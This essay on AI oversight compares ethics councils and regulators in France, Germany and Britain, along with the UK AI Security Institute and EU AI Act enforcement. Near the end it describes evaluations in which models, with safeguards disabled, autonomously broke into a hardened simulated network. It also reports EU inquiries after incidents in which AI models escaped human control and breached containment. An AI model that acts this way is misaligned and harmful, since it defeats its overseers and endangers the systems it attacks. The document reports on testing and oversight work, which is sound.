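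According to CIANum's *Protéger sans empêcher*, the commission had nine members and held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, regulators, child protection associations and others. Two of its three co-chairs were psychiatrists. The third was Serena Villata, a computer scientist who served on the pilot committee and now sits on both the CCNEN and CIANum, as she explains in CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*. Another commission member, the law professor Célia Zolynski, also served on the pilot committee and sits on the CCNEN. The commission therefore included two CCNEN members, although the government had passed over the CCNEN itself.

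The commission reported on 10 November 2026 and made 18 recommendations. It worried that people hand over more and more of their thinking to AI, that chatbots designed to flatter and seem human make users emotionally dependent, and that cheap deepfakes, mostly aimed at women, add to online violence. It also found that 16% of the French had used generative AI to refine their vote in the last municipal elections. Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) lists several of the proposals. Developers of consumer systems would have to pass a multidisciplinary risk assessment before release and strictly limit excessive flattery and human-like behaviour from the design stage. Schools would teach children about AI from an early age, and ministries would set up a rapid-response protocol for threats such as manipulated information.

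The CNPEN had already asked manufacturers in 2021 to limit the personification of chatbots, and in 2023 it had proposed tests before release. The commission had better evidence and far more witnesses, and it went further by making release conditional on an assessment. But one of its main themes, people's attachment to machines that talk, had been the CNPEN's theme five years earlier. The minister may have made her choice simply because the CCNEN's members had been in place for less than six months. Even so, two state bodies now have almost the same mission of informing debate about digital technology, and a minister can pick whichever she prefers.

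Research institutions such as the national research centre (CNRS), Inria and the atomic energy commission (CEA) also have ethics committees. The CNRS ethics committee (2024) examined chatbots and cited the pilot committee's opinions.

None of these bodies can penalise a company, but the data protection authority, the CNIL, can do so when an AI system misuses personal data. The CNIL (2024) described its AI service, founded in 2023, as a team of five with skills in law, machine learning and cognitive science. The service also publishes studies, including a July 2024 series on how AI may influence elections. Debaets and colleagues observe that the CNIL keeps absorbing questions that border on data protection, and they report that some legal scholars think such authorities are taking over work that belongs to judges.

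The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), which the government launched in January 2025, is responsible for testing. It is a network of existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency, Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team of data scientists that helps regulators. Its tasks are to study AI risks to national security, support the regulators, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models.

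In September 2025 the government published a plan to divide enforcement of the AI Act among existing authorities. The plan needs legislation to take effect. Under it, the consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, coordinates the authorities. The CNIL oversees many of the sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, hiring and policing. Financial supervisors oversee credit scoring, and the medicines agency oversees medical devices. The plan gives neither ethics committee a role, though the computer scientist Fabien Tarissan is a member of both the CNIL and the CCNEN.

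## How has the German Ethics Council dealt with AI without a new mandate?

Germany made no institutional change like those in Greece and France when AI became a political subject. Its Ethics Council still wrote a 287-page opinion on AI, and the Council's founding law did not prevent it from doing so.

### What the 2007 law allows

The Ethics Council Act requires the council to pursue the "questions of ethics, society, science, medicine and law" that research and development raise, along with the probable consequences for individuals and society. The life sciences are its main field but not its only one, so the council could write about schools or social media without an amendment like the Greek one. It has since taken up subjects further from the life sciences. It published an opinion on climate justice in March 2024 and, as the German Ethics Council's *Infobrief* (2026) reports, devoted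 its 2026 annual conference to protecting democracy.

The German Ethics Council first dealt with AI through health, in opinions on big data in 2017 and care robots in 2020. In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked the council for an opinion on the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag had already set up a study commission on AI, and the council says its opinion was meant to give the political debate a more fundamental basis. Schäuble was therefore asking more for philosophy than for draft rules, which explains much of the opinion's content. His request was an exception, since the council usually chooses its own subjects.

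The President of the Bundestag formally appoints the 26 members for four years, renewable once. Under the act, they should cover scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal concerns. Computing is not listed, though a computer scientist can be appointed under science. In 2023 the council had 24 members, including four professors with doctorates in theology and a regional bishop, but no professor of computer science. The members whose work was closest to AI were Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology, and Armin Grunwald of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, who studies the social consequences of technology.

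The council can hire experts, since the act allows it to commission reports and its rules let it consult specialists. Its budget is also comfortable for such a body. The German Ethics Council's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) reports a budget of two million euros for the year and lists twelve office staff, four of them half-time.

### The argument about reason and responsibility

The central question of the German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines*, published on 20 March 2023, is whether AI increases or diminishes "human authorship", the experience of being the originator of events. The council regards authorship as a basis of autonomy, our ability to guide our actions by principles we have set ourselves.

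The council begins its argument with intelligence. Narrow AI simulates a human ability in one domain and broad AI does so across many, which the council treats as a difference of degree. Strong AI would differ in kind. The council reserves that term for a machine that has mental states, insight and emotions, not one that merely imitates them perfectly.

The council then divides reason into theoretical reason, aimed at knowledge, and practical reason, aimed at responsible action. AI systems process information, learn and draw logical conclusions, so they seem to share something with theoretical reason. But the council holds that existing systems do not understand what they process, have no intentions, and do not refer to any reality beyond language. Practical reason requires even more. The council lists eight components, including empathy, the weighing of conflicting values, the ability to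 justify a moral judgement, and impulse control. It argues that these form a web and that people have them only as living bodies in a society and culture, so a machine that mastered a few of them separately would still not have reason.

The council defines an action, in the strict sense, as purposeful, intentional and controlled. Machines have no intentions of their own, so they do not act, however much they change the world. Only someone who can act can bear moral responsibility, so machines cannot. If they could, we would have to treat them as persons, which the council considers inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future. Responsibility for what a system does stays with the people behind it, including those who run the institutions that use it.

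The weakest step is the one about intentions, which the council assumes more than it proves. Functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays in a system, would say that a machine has intentions if something inside it plays the right role. The council answers them with John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following instructions. Functionalists have long replied that the person and the instructions together might understand Chinese even though the person alone does not. The council's other argument, that human reason depends on having a body, shows that a machine would not reason as we do, but it may not show that a machine could not reason at all.

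Someone who suspects that advanced AI systems have goals of their own can still agree with the council that a human being or a company must answer for the damage these systems cause, just as a dog's owner is liable for a bite even though the dog presumably has intentions.

### The authorship test in four fields

When people delegate a task to a machine, the council asks whether this expands or diminishes human options for action, or replaces the human altogether. It considers everyone affected, because the results can differ. Software that saves an official an hour may deprive a benefit claimant of her only chance to explain herself. The council also considers slow effects, such as the loss of skills that people stop practising and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's result more readily than a person's. Automation bias can turn a system that only advises into one that in effect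 decides.

The council applied the test to four fields. It chose them because AI has spread through them to different degrees and because all involve large inequalities of power.

In medicine, image-recognition software can find tumours earlier and relieve doctors of routine work, which expands what doctors and patients can do. But it reduces their options if doctors forget how to read the images or approve its results without checking. Psychotherapy apps come closest to replacing professionals, since some people use them without a therapist. The council sees their appeal for people who would otherwise get help late or never, but worries about quality, privacy and emotional attachment to an app. Its firmest recommendation is that AI must not fully replace doctors, even where staff are scarce, because patients in complex treatment need a person who takes responsibility for it. It also wants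 all relevant patients to have access to any AI application that careful studies have shown to be better than conventional treatment. These recommendations would conflict if an AI working alone did better than a doctor using one. The council would presumably keep the doctor, which is defensible, but some patients might get worse treatment as a result.

For schools, the council says that the more of a teacher's work a product takes over, the more rigorously it must be evaluated. A program for one learning module worries the council much less than a tutoring system that takes over the teacher's role. The most controversial products analyse video or audio from the classroom to measure pupils' attention and emotions. The council recommended against such monitoring with current technology. Some members would allow it in the future if it demonstrably improved learning without an unacceptable loss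 of privacy, while others wanted a ban.

In public communication, algorithms choose what people see on social media. This saves users time, but they no longer decide for themselves what is relevant, and companies that depend on advertising have reason to favour whatever keeps people watching. The council admits that the data on the extent of filter bubbles and false news are unclear and partly contradictory, but it still thinks the mechanisms matter enough to act on. One of its bolder proposals is for Europe to consider a public digital platform alongside the commercial ones, perhaps run by a foundation to keep it independent of the state.

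The most practical idea in the opinion concerns public administration. Authorities use software to help decide who gets social benefits, which children may be in danger, and where crimes are likely. In Austria, a system called AMAS predicts jobseekers' chances of finding work, and critics say it puts saving money ahead of what each person needs. Officials normally have to explain why they disagree with such a system, but not why they agree. The council suggests examining whether to reverse this, so that officials would have to justify following the software instead of departing from it. A legislature could write this rule into law without resolving questions about machine intentions.

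The council made 39 recommendations for the four fields and added ten that apply to all of them. The most important of the ten is that any technical process must end with a person who has the power to decide and is able and obliged to take responsibility for the decision. Grunwald put it more simply in Helmholtz's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), saying, "We insist that people continue to have the final word."

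### The missing subject: dangerous abilities

The council deliberately did not focus on the law, although EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act at the time. It also said little about general-purpose models. ChatGPT had been available for less than four months, and appears in the English summary as an example of software whose texts readers often cannot recognise as computer-generated.

The opinion does not address whether such a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or who should test for this. Its closest recommendation is that those who plan widespread or hard-to-avoid technologies should anticipate "dual use", meaning that the same technology can serve harmful ends, and set high standards for security and privacy. The council adds that open-source methods may be a suitable way to ensure and verify this. That makes sense for a welfare office's software,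 which citizens should be able to inspect, but it is much riskier for a frontier model, because nobody can recall one after its release. The French pilot committee recognised this problem three months later in its opinion on generative AI.

Bad timing explains only part of the gap. The council's definitions also draw attention away from dangerous abilities. The council treats the step from narrow to broad AI as a matter of degree and reserves the major threshold for machines that feel and understand. But a model that feels nothing can still write an effective computer virus. A reader who used these categories to judge risk would watch for consciousness when they should watch what the system can do.

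The authorship test could cover such dangers. A model that lets an amateur shut down a hospital's computers expands the attacker's options and reduces everyone else's, and the council explicitly says that gains for some people must not come at the expense of others. The council did not apply the test to these dangers because it had chosen four fields where the main worry is how institutions and companies treat the people who depend on them.

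### Since 2023: neurotechnology and children

The German Ethics Council's *Jahresbericht 2023* calls AI a standing theme of that year's work, but it did not remain one for long. A newly composed council began work in November 2024, and in January 2025 its members publicly debated five proposals for their first opinions, none of which was about AI in general. They chose long-term care and neurotechnology, and postponed a proposal about state regulation.

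The council's work on neurotechnology also involves AI, since progress in AI is a main reason why devices that read brain activity are improving. The working group's spokesman, Aldo Faisal, is a computer scientist, a kind of member the council lacked in 2023. In a notice for a hearing on 19 March 2026, the German Ethics Council (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was making neurotechnology ever more useful as a consumer product. The council was still working on this opinion in July, five months after the two French committees adopted theirs.

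A second request from the Bundestag led to the council's most specific advice on chatbots so far. In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, the current President of the Bundestag, asked the council to examine the ethics of restricting young people's use of social media. The council used an accelerated procedure, which its rules allow in urgent cases, and published its answer on 11 June 2026. It advised against a new statutory minimum age and instead recommended restricting particular content and functions by age, banning features that encourage excessive use, and giving parents much better tools. One of its 13 recommendations is that youth protection must take more account of the risks of generative AI.

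The German Ethics Council's *Protection, Participation and Empowerment of Children and Adolescents in the Digital World* (2026) describes a gap in the law on chatbots. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to protect minors, but it covers services that make users' content public, and most chatbots do not. The AI Act applies to chatbots but has no explicit, easily manageable rules on protecting children from them. The treaty between the German states on youth protection in the media does not fully cover a chatbot that only responds to what its user types. So a child may have stronger legal protection on a video platform than in a private conversation with a chatbot. Yet the council's press conference statements, *Statements anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Ad-hoc-Stellungnahme* (2026), list AI chatbots among the services designed to keep people using them for as long as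 possible.

This is more useful to a legislator than most of the 2023 opinion, because it identifies which law fails and why. Much like France, Germany also had two bodies working on the same issue. The federal government appointed an expert commission on protecting children online in September 2025, a month before Klöckner's request. But the two bodies did talk to each other, and the council thanked the commission for a progress report from which it had "benefited greatly".

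### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels of risk

Germany had already received detailed advice on regulating AI from the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), which no longer exists. The federal government set up the commission in 2018 and gave it one year. According to the International Institute of Communications (2020), the government asked it about algorithmic decisions, AI, and data. The commission made 75 recommendations in its October 2019 report.

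The commission's opinion centres on a five-level scale that sorts algorithmic systems by their potential for harm, meaning how likely and how severe the harm would be. Level 1 systems have little or no such potential and need no special rules; a program that runs a drinks machine would be one example. Operators of level 2 systems, which have some potential for harm, might have to publish a risk assessment, and authorities could check the systems once they are in use. At level 3, where harm is regular or significant, an authority might also have to approve a system in advance. For level 4 systems, whose potential for harm is serious, the commission suggested a live interface through which a supervisor could monitor them continuously. Level 5 systems have an untenable potential for harm, and the commission would ban them completely or partially.

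The EU AI Act later used a similar scale with fewer levels. Both scales mainly rate a system by its use, which works well for credit scoring but badly for a model that millions of people use for different things. In 2019 hardly anyone was regulating with such models in mind. Still, level 4 of the earlier scale comes closer to what a frontier model might need than anything in the council's 2023 opinion, because a supervisor who watches a system continuously might notice an ability nobody predicted.

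The Data Ethics Commission and the council differed in speed, membership and advice. The commission finished in a little over a year, while the council took about 29 months from Schäuble's request. The commission's 16 members included the federal data protection commissioner, the head of the consumer federation, the president of the main industry association and the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster. Its members were people who write, enforce or live under technology law, and it had fewer philosophers than the council and no bishop. Their advice reflected this difference, as the commission listed "risk-adapted regulation and effective oversight of algorithmic systems" among its guiding aims, whereas the council explored what it means to act. Simon sat on both bodies and also led the council's work on children in 2026.

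The commission was the better adviser for a government drafting an AI law. But it was temporary, so it could not revise the scale when ChatGPT appeared three years later. The Ethics Council still existed and could have taken up general-purpose models without anyone's permission, but its members chose other subjects in 2025. A standing body with a broad mandate can return to a question as the technology changes, but it is not required to.

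### Who enforces the AI Act in Germany

The federal government's draft implementing law of September 2025 names the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecommunications, energy, post and railways, as Germany's main market surveillance authority for the AI Act. Authorities that already supervise products such as medical devices remain responsible for the AI in them, and the financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for AI at the companies it oversees. This is close to the Greek and French arrangements, except that Greece gave the largest role to its data protection authority.

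The Ethics Council has no power to supervise AI and has not asked for it. In 2023 it called for "well-equipped institutions" to supervise AI in sensitive areas but did not propose itself as one. Its proposals for protecting children largely rely on the Digital Services Act. The Federal Network Agency coordinates enforcement of that act in Germany.

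## Why does Britain keep bioethics and AI in separate institutions?

The Greek, French and German councils work on AI under a law, a decree or a mandate from the state. In Britain a charity, the Nuffield Foundation, made the main decision when it created the Ada Lovelace Institute for data and AI in 2018 instead of widening the remit of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics.

### A national council outside the state

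The Nuffield Council on Bioethics does much the same job as the CCNE, but no minister appoints its members or sets its budget. Its three funders have paid equal shares since 1994, and their current funding runs until the end of 2028, according to the Council's *Our funding*. This arrangement makes the Council more independent of governments than of science, because two of the funders, Wellcome and the Medical Research Council, also pay for research of the kind it examines.

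The Nuffield Council on Bioethics sets its own agenda. Its strategy to 2028, *Making ethics matter* (2024), lists three tests for taking on a new subject. The work must help to put ethics at the centre of decisions about biomedicine and health, there must be good reasons to do it now, and the Council must have knowledge, skills and resources that others lack. Ministers can also ask for advice, but they rarely have. The Council has published 80 reports and other works in 35 years, and the government first commissioned an independent review from it in 2022, on disputes over the care of critically ill children.

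### The reasons given in 2017

In October 2017 the deputy chief executive of techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, suggested that data and AI needed an institution like the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Hugh Whittall, then the Council's director, called this flattering but pointed out that its remit was "limited to bio-related developments". He said the Council would keep a "watching brief" on AI in those fields. He expected advice on AI in general to come from work by the Royal Society and the British Academy, with partners including the Nuffield Foundation.

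In the summer of 2017, the Nuffield Foundation announced plans for an independent "Convention on Data Ethics". The government announced its own advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, in November, but the Foundation went ahead with its plans. Its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) describes the Convention as a space "upstream of government and regulation", where people could discuss problems before ministers had to act on them.

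Tim Gardam, the Foundation's chief executive, explained the thinking most fully in a speech that December, *Social well-being and data ethics* (Gardam, 2017). He argued that the agenda was too wide for any one body. The Information Commissioner would regulate privacy and consent, and the government's new centre would advise ministers, regulators and industry. But both were arms of government, and he wanted an independent place where people with different interests could think further ahead. He took as a model the Nuffield Council, whose influence he thought came partly from its lack of formal powers. It had become a forum where leading scientists were willing to share their thinking openly.

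Gardam also explained why bioethics was an imperfect guide. Ethics has always been a formal part of medicine. New medical techniques mostly come from universities and companies that already scrutinise research, and they reach the public slowly, through a few people with the power to introduce them. Digital products come from countless people and companies, and can go from an idea to public use almost at once.

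Gardam's argument about breadth does not really explain the choice, since "data and AI" is about as broad a subject as a single institute could have. The contrast between medicine and digital technology is a better reason, because it suggests that the new body would need different people and have to work faster. But in the same speech Gardam himself called the separation of bioethics from wider data ethics "increasingly problematic", and he did not say how the Convention would solve the problem.

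Two practical reasons that Gardam did not mention probably mattered too. The Nuffield Foundation supplied only a third of the Council's money, so it could not have widened the Council's task on its own. The Medical Research Council would have had to help pay for advice on, say, facial recognition in shopping centres. The Foundation also likes to start institutions. Its *Strategic Review* describes institution building as a hallmark of its past work, and its examples include the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the statistics website Our World in Data.

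In March 2018 the Nuffield Foundation committed £5 million over five years to the new body, the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Council and techUK were among its founding partners. The announcement was timely because that month a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian for the first time, and newspapers were widely reporting the claim that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. Colette Bowe, a trustee of the Foundation, complained that the public often examines such technology only after something goes wrong. In 1991 the Council's founders had similarly hoped to discuss new biological techniques before they caused public anxiety.

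### The Council's watching brief

Two months later the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its own main paper on AI, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research*. This short briefing note surveys uses and problems and makes no formal recommendations. In one of its examples, a program that predicted complications in pneumonia patients wrongly advised doctors to send those with asthma home, because it could not take the context into account. The note also covers biased data, responsibility for mistakes, patients who cannot tell whether they are talking to a person, and the possibility that AI could make cyber-attacks cheaper and larger. It leaves open whether the state should regulate AI as a distinct area or adapt the rules in each field.

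The Nuffield Council on Bioethics did not try to answer that question later. In its press release, Whittall said that the issues in the note "set out an agenda" for the government's new centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Council's earlier work still had some effect on AI, since a 2019 government code for health technology adopted principles the Council had written for data projects.

AI is not one of the three priorities in the Council's current strategy, which are reproduction and families, the mind and brain, and the environment and health. The closest topics are computational models of the brain and the security of brain data. The remit only partly explains this, because the Council can interpret health broadly. It is now studying solar radiation management (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), so it could presumably also study the chatbots that people consult about their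 symptoms. But general AI would struggle to meet the Council's criterion that others lack the skills for the work, because the Foundation has set up a separate institute that has them.

The Council's horizon scan of November 2025, a short paper on coming issues for the Council of Europe, shows the same pattern. Four of its eight headings cover AI, one each for genomics, clinical practice, drug discovery, and climate and health. All four are about uses in medicine and public health, such as software that forecasts a patient's risks from doctors' notes, or models that forecast air quality. The paper does not discuss general-purpose models as a separate subject. In Britain, Ada would presumably write an opinion like the Cypriot committee's on AI and political thought.

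### Predicting illness from DNA

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics did its largest piece of work on AI jointly with the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Council announced the project, on AI and genomics (the study of a person's whole DNA), in July 2021. In their first report, published in 2023, they observed that researchers had often studied the ethics of the two technologies separately but had paid comparatively little attention to their combined use.

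The final report, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Predicting* (2024), concerns "AI-powered genomic health prediction", which relies on polygenic scores. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variations to estimate how likely someone is to develop a disease, compared with the rest of the population. Researchers can calculate them without AI, and usually do, but AI works better for some of the more complex methods. The partners wanted to know how the National Health Service (NHS) could use such predictions over the next five to ten years in a way that justified the risks and the cost.

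They interviewed experts, commissioned an independent legal analysis and mapped 16 possible futures by combining two possible outcomes for each of four uncertainties. Outside experts helped to describe four of these futures in detail. In one, the NHS offered predictions only in extreme cases.

The partners then took the four futures to a public panel of 24 people, half from around Manchester and half from around Peterborough. In August and September 2023 the members learned about the subject on an online forum, attended a one-day workshop in their own area, and met online twice as a single group. They questioned a genetic counsellor and a specialist from Genomics England, the government's genomics company. The organisers could not afford to recruit in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, so the panel did not represent the whole country.

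Panel members liked the technology in the abstract but became more sceptical when they considered how the NHS might use it. The partners admit that they may have encouraged this scepticism by concentrating their questions on what people would need to feel comfortable. Members worried most consistently about what would happen to their data. One imagined a bank refusing a mortgage because the applicant might die within ten years. Many feared that insurers would charge people more because of their genes, or make them prove that they were following health advice. A minority thought that automated advice might still be better than the current wait for a doctor.

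The partners concluded that the predictions could help some patients, especially by showing who will respond badly to a drug, but may currently be an ineffective way to prevent disease across a population. Genes seem to explain only a small part of the risk for many common conditions. Most scoring systems also rely on data from people of European ancestry, so they can perform badly for everyone else. Scientists disagree about whether larger and more varied datasets will fix these problems.

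The partners therefore advised the NHS against rolling the technology out widely and said doctors should use it only when they clearly need the extra information. They wanted the medicines regulator to set minimum standards of accuracy first, and the NHS to be able to offer genetic counselling to everyone who receives a prediction. They also wanted the law to always treat genomic data as personal data and to ban insurers from using predictive genetic results for any kind of insurance. British insurers currently restrict their use of these results only through a voluntary code, which has exceptions.

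This advice does not entirely match what the panel said. Members wanted wide and fair access, so they objected to the future in which only extreme cases received predictions. But many also wanted small trials before any wide use, and the partners' evidence on accuracy was a good reason to follow that more cautious wish, since giving everyone an inaccurate test does not make it fairer.

Neither partner could easily have done all this alone. The Council had worked on genetics since its first report, on genetic screening, in 1993, and knew the long argument about consent, counselling and insurance. Ada knew data law and the technology industry, which matters for two problems the study covers. The NHS could become dependent on a private supplier whose system it cannot audit, and under British law the same genomic dataset may or may not count as personal data, depending on what its holder can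 do with it. A bioethics council could have hired a lawyer for the second problem, but it might not have known to look for the first. Cooperation was slow, however. The partners describe a two-year project, but just over three years passed between the announcement and the final report.

### General-purpose AI in the two strategies

Only the Ada Lovelace Institute plans work on general-purpose AI. Its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) has four objectives: to find out what "AI in the public interest" would mean to different communities, to shape the use of AI in public services, to improve the incentives for managing risk, and to spread power over AI more widely. The strategy mentions foundation models, and the institute intends to help policymakers prepare for advanced AI assistants and agents and for disruption in the labour market. It is mainly interested in how AI affects people and who profits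 from it. It does not plan to test models, which is the AI Security Institute's job.

Ada is also cautious about how far AI will advance. Its director, Gaia Marcus, writes in the strategy that experts cannot agree on the path to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly any mental task) or on "whether it is even achievable". She counts the idea that AI is an existential threat among several stories that will each prove incomplete, but she allows for an unprecedented acceleration in AI capabilities within years or decades. Her caution was easier to defend in September 2025 than it is now, and it could lead an institute to give too little thought to the most capable systems.

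The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has left AI to the Ada Lovelace Institute. In *The future of artificial intelligence and data-driven technology*, which marked the Nuffield Foundation's eightieth anniversary in 2023, Fran Bennett, the institute's interim director, discussed generative AI and its regulation. David Archard, the Council's chair, warned of "existential threats to humanity", but his examples came from brain enhancement, reproductive medicine, pandemics and the environment.

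### Gains and costs

In Britain, the Nuffield Foundation announced the specialist Ada Lovelace Institute about nine months after publishing its first plan, whereas France took more than six years to fill its digital committee. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been able to keep its time for embryos and brains, unlike the Greek commission. The Council and the Institute can still work together when a subject clearly belongs to both, as they did on the genomics study.

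Problems are more likely when a subject does not clearly belong to either body. The Council's 2025 scan covers the prospect of AI designing entirely new molecules for medicine and, under a separate biosecurity heading, "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. It does not consider whether AI that helps to design a drug could also help someone design a weapon. The scan is only a few pages long, so one omission proves little, but Ada's strategy also leaves this question out. So even if the AI Security Institute measures the danger, neither ethics body has made it a priority to weigh that danger against the medical benefits.

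Private funding also has mixed effects. No minister can leave either body without members, as happened in France, or cut its budget after an awkward report. Ada can also raise money elsewhere. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuffield Foundation* page records a two-year, $500,000 grant for Ada from 2023. But both bodies depend on funders who may change their minds, and unlike the Greek commission, neither has a legal right to comment on draft laws.

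Gardam thought that a lack of formal powers had helped the Council. That may be true in medicine, where the Council works alongside regulators with strong powers over fertility treatment and human tissue, who can turn a good argument into a rule. When he proposed Ada, the only comparable regulator he could name for data and AI was the Information Commissioner, whose main concern is privacy. Ada was independent like the Council, but it had no similar set of regulators to act on its arguments.

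## Who has the expertise and powers that AI oversight needs?

In 2017, when Gardam proposed what became the Ada Lovelace Institute, neither Britain nor the European Union had a public body that tested advanced AI models, or a regulator whose main job was AI. Both have since filled part of that gap. Britain's AI Security Institute has engineers, computers and access to unreleased models, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The EU's authorities can demand documents, restrict a model and impose fines, but they have less experience of testing. Ethics councils lack both the testing resources and the legal powers.

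### How the AI Security Institute tests a model

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025. At the same time, ministers narrowed its remit to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, leaving out bias and freedom of speech, which ethics councils often write about. In 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, nearly forty times that of the German Ethics Council, which is well funded for such a body.

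Besides money and staff, the institute needs models to test, but it cannot compel developers to provide them. It relies on voluntary agreements, which grew out of promises that leading companies made at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Developers can therefore decide how early the testers see a model and for how long. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

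An evaluation starts from a particular harm, for instance that a model might break into a company's network without expert help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute looked for evidence in three ways when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first was benchmarks, sets of separate problems that each test a skill. Benchmarks are cheap to run and make models easy to compare, but a model that does well on them may not be able to combine those skills in a real attack. So the institute also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to combine many skills over a long attack. The testers give the model a goal, a starting point and tools for running commands, then let it work alone. They repeat the exercise because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Finally, they test the safeguards, the refusals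 and filters that a developer adds to stop the model from helping an attacker.

### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. On 1 December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had solved the hardest of them.

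Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. Designers had planted a weak path for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, which followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. A model therefore had to find a way in that the range's designers did not know about.

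GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% on this network would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty. The institute also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

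These figures do not show that an OpenAI customer can break into a well-run company. Thesis9 (2026) notes in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders might well notice an intruder over fifteen hours. But the institute had good reason to turn the safeguards off, because it wanted to know what the model could do if someone got around them or stole the model. Since all three models presumably faced the same network with the same advantages, the jump from total failure to total success is real.

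Running the models was cheaper than building the network they were tested on. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would cost about $2,000. The network took five months of specialist work and then failed to stop either of the newest models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". So a testing body cannot build its tests once and reuse them for years, as a laboratory might with a crash test for cars.

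No ethics council could have produced this finding, because it required a version of the model without safeguards, a hardened network to test it on, and people who could tell whether the model had found a new route or merely benefited from the setup error. The finding was also immediately useful, since the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The timing was less satisfactory. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI launched the model soon afterwards, and the public report came out about two weeks after the launch. The institute may have told OpenAI its results privately, but nobody else could use them to argue about whether the release should go ahead.

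### Who can act on such a finding under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power that the British institute lacks. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

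The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk or, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to recall is really only useful for models that a company runs on its own servers, since nobody can retrieve copies that people have downloaded.

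A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office. It can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the European Commission can respond by using its powers of investigation. The Commission appointed the members in June 2026, and according to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* they have already helped with one investigation. The panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in which models escaped human control. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and describe what they had since changed in their safety practices. At its 23 November meeting, the panel heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions and discussed how to begin its own work on cyber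 risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

For most other AI systems, national market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. For a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the authority can see the documentation and the data the developer used to train and test it. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other ways of checking have failed. It can order a company to correct a dangerous system or take it off the market. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches.

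These powers take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the fines for breaking them since August 2025. The Act originally set August 2026 for most duties on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until those duties apply, even a well-staffed authority has little to enforce on the uses that worry ethics councils most.

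A regulator with the power to test AI models also needs people who can do it. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that number included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has many duties besides examining frontier AI. It will depend partly on outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications such evaluators need and how independent they must be. Independence is difficult because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them.

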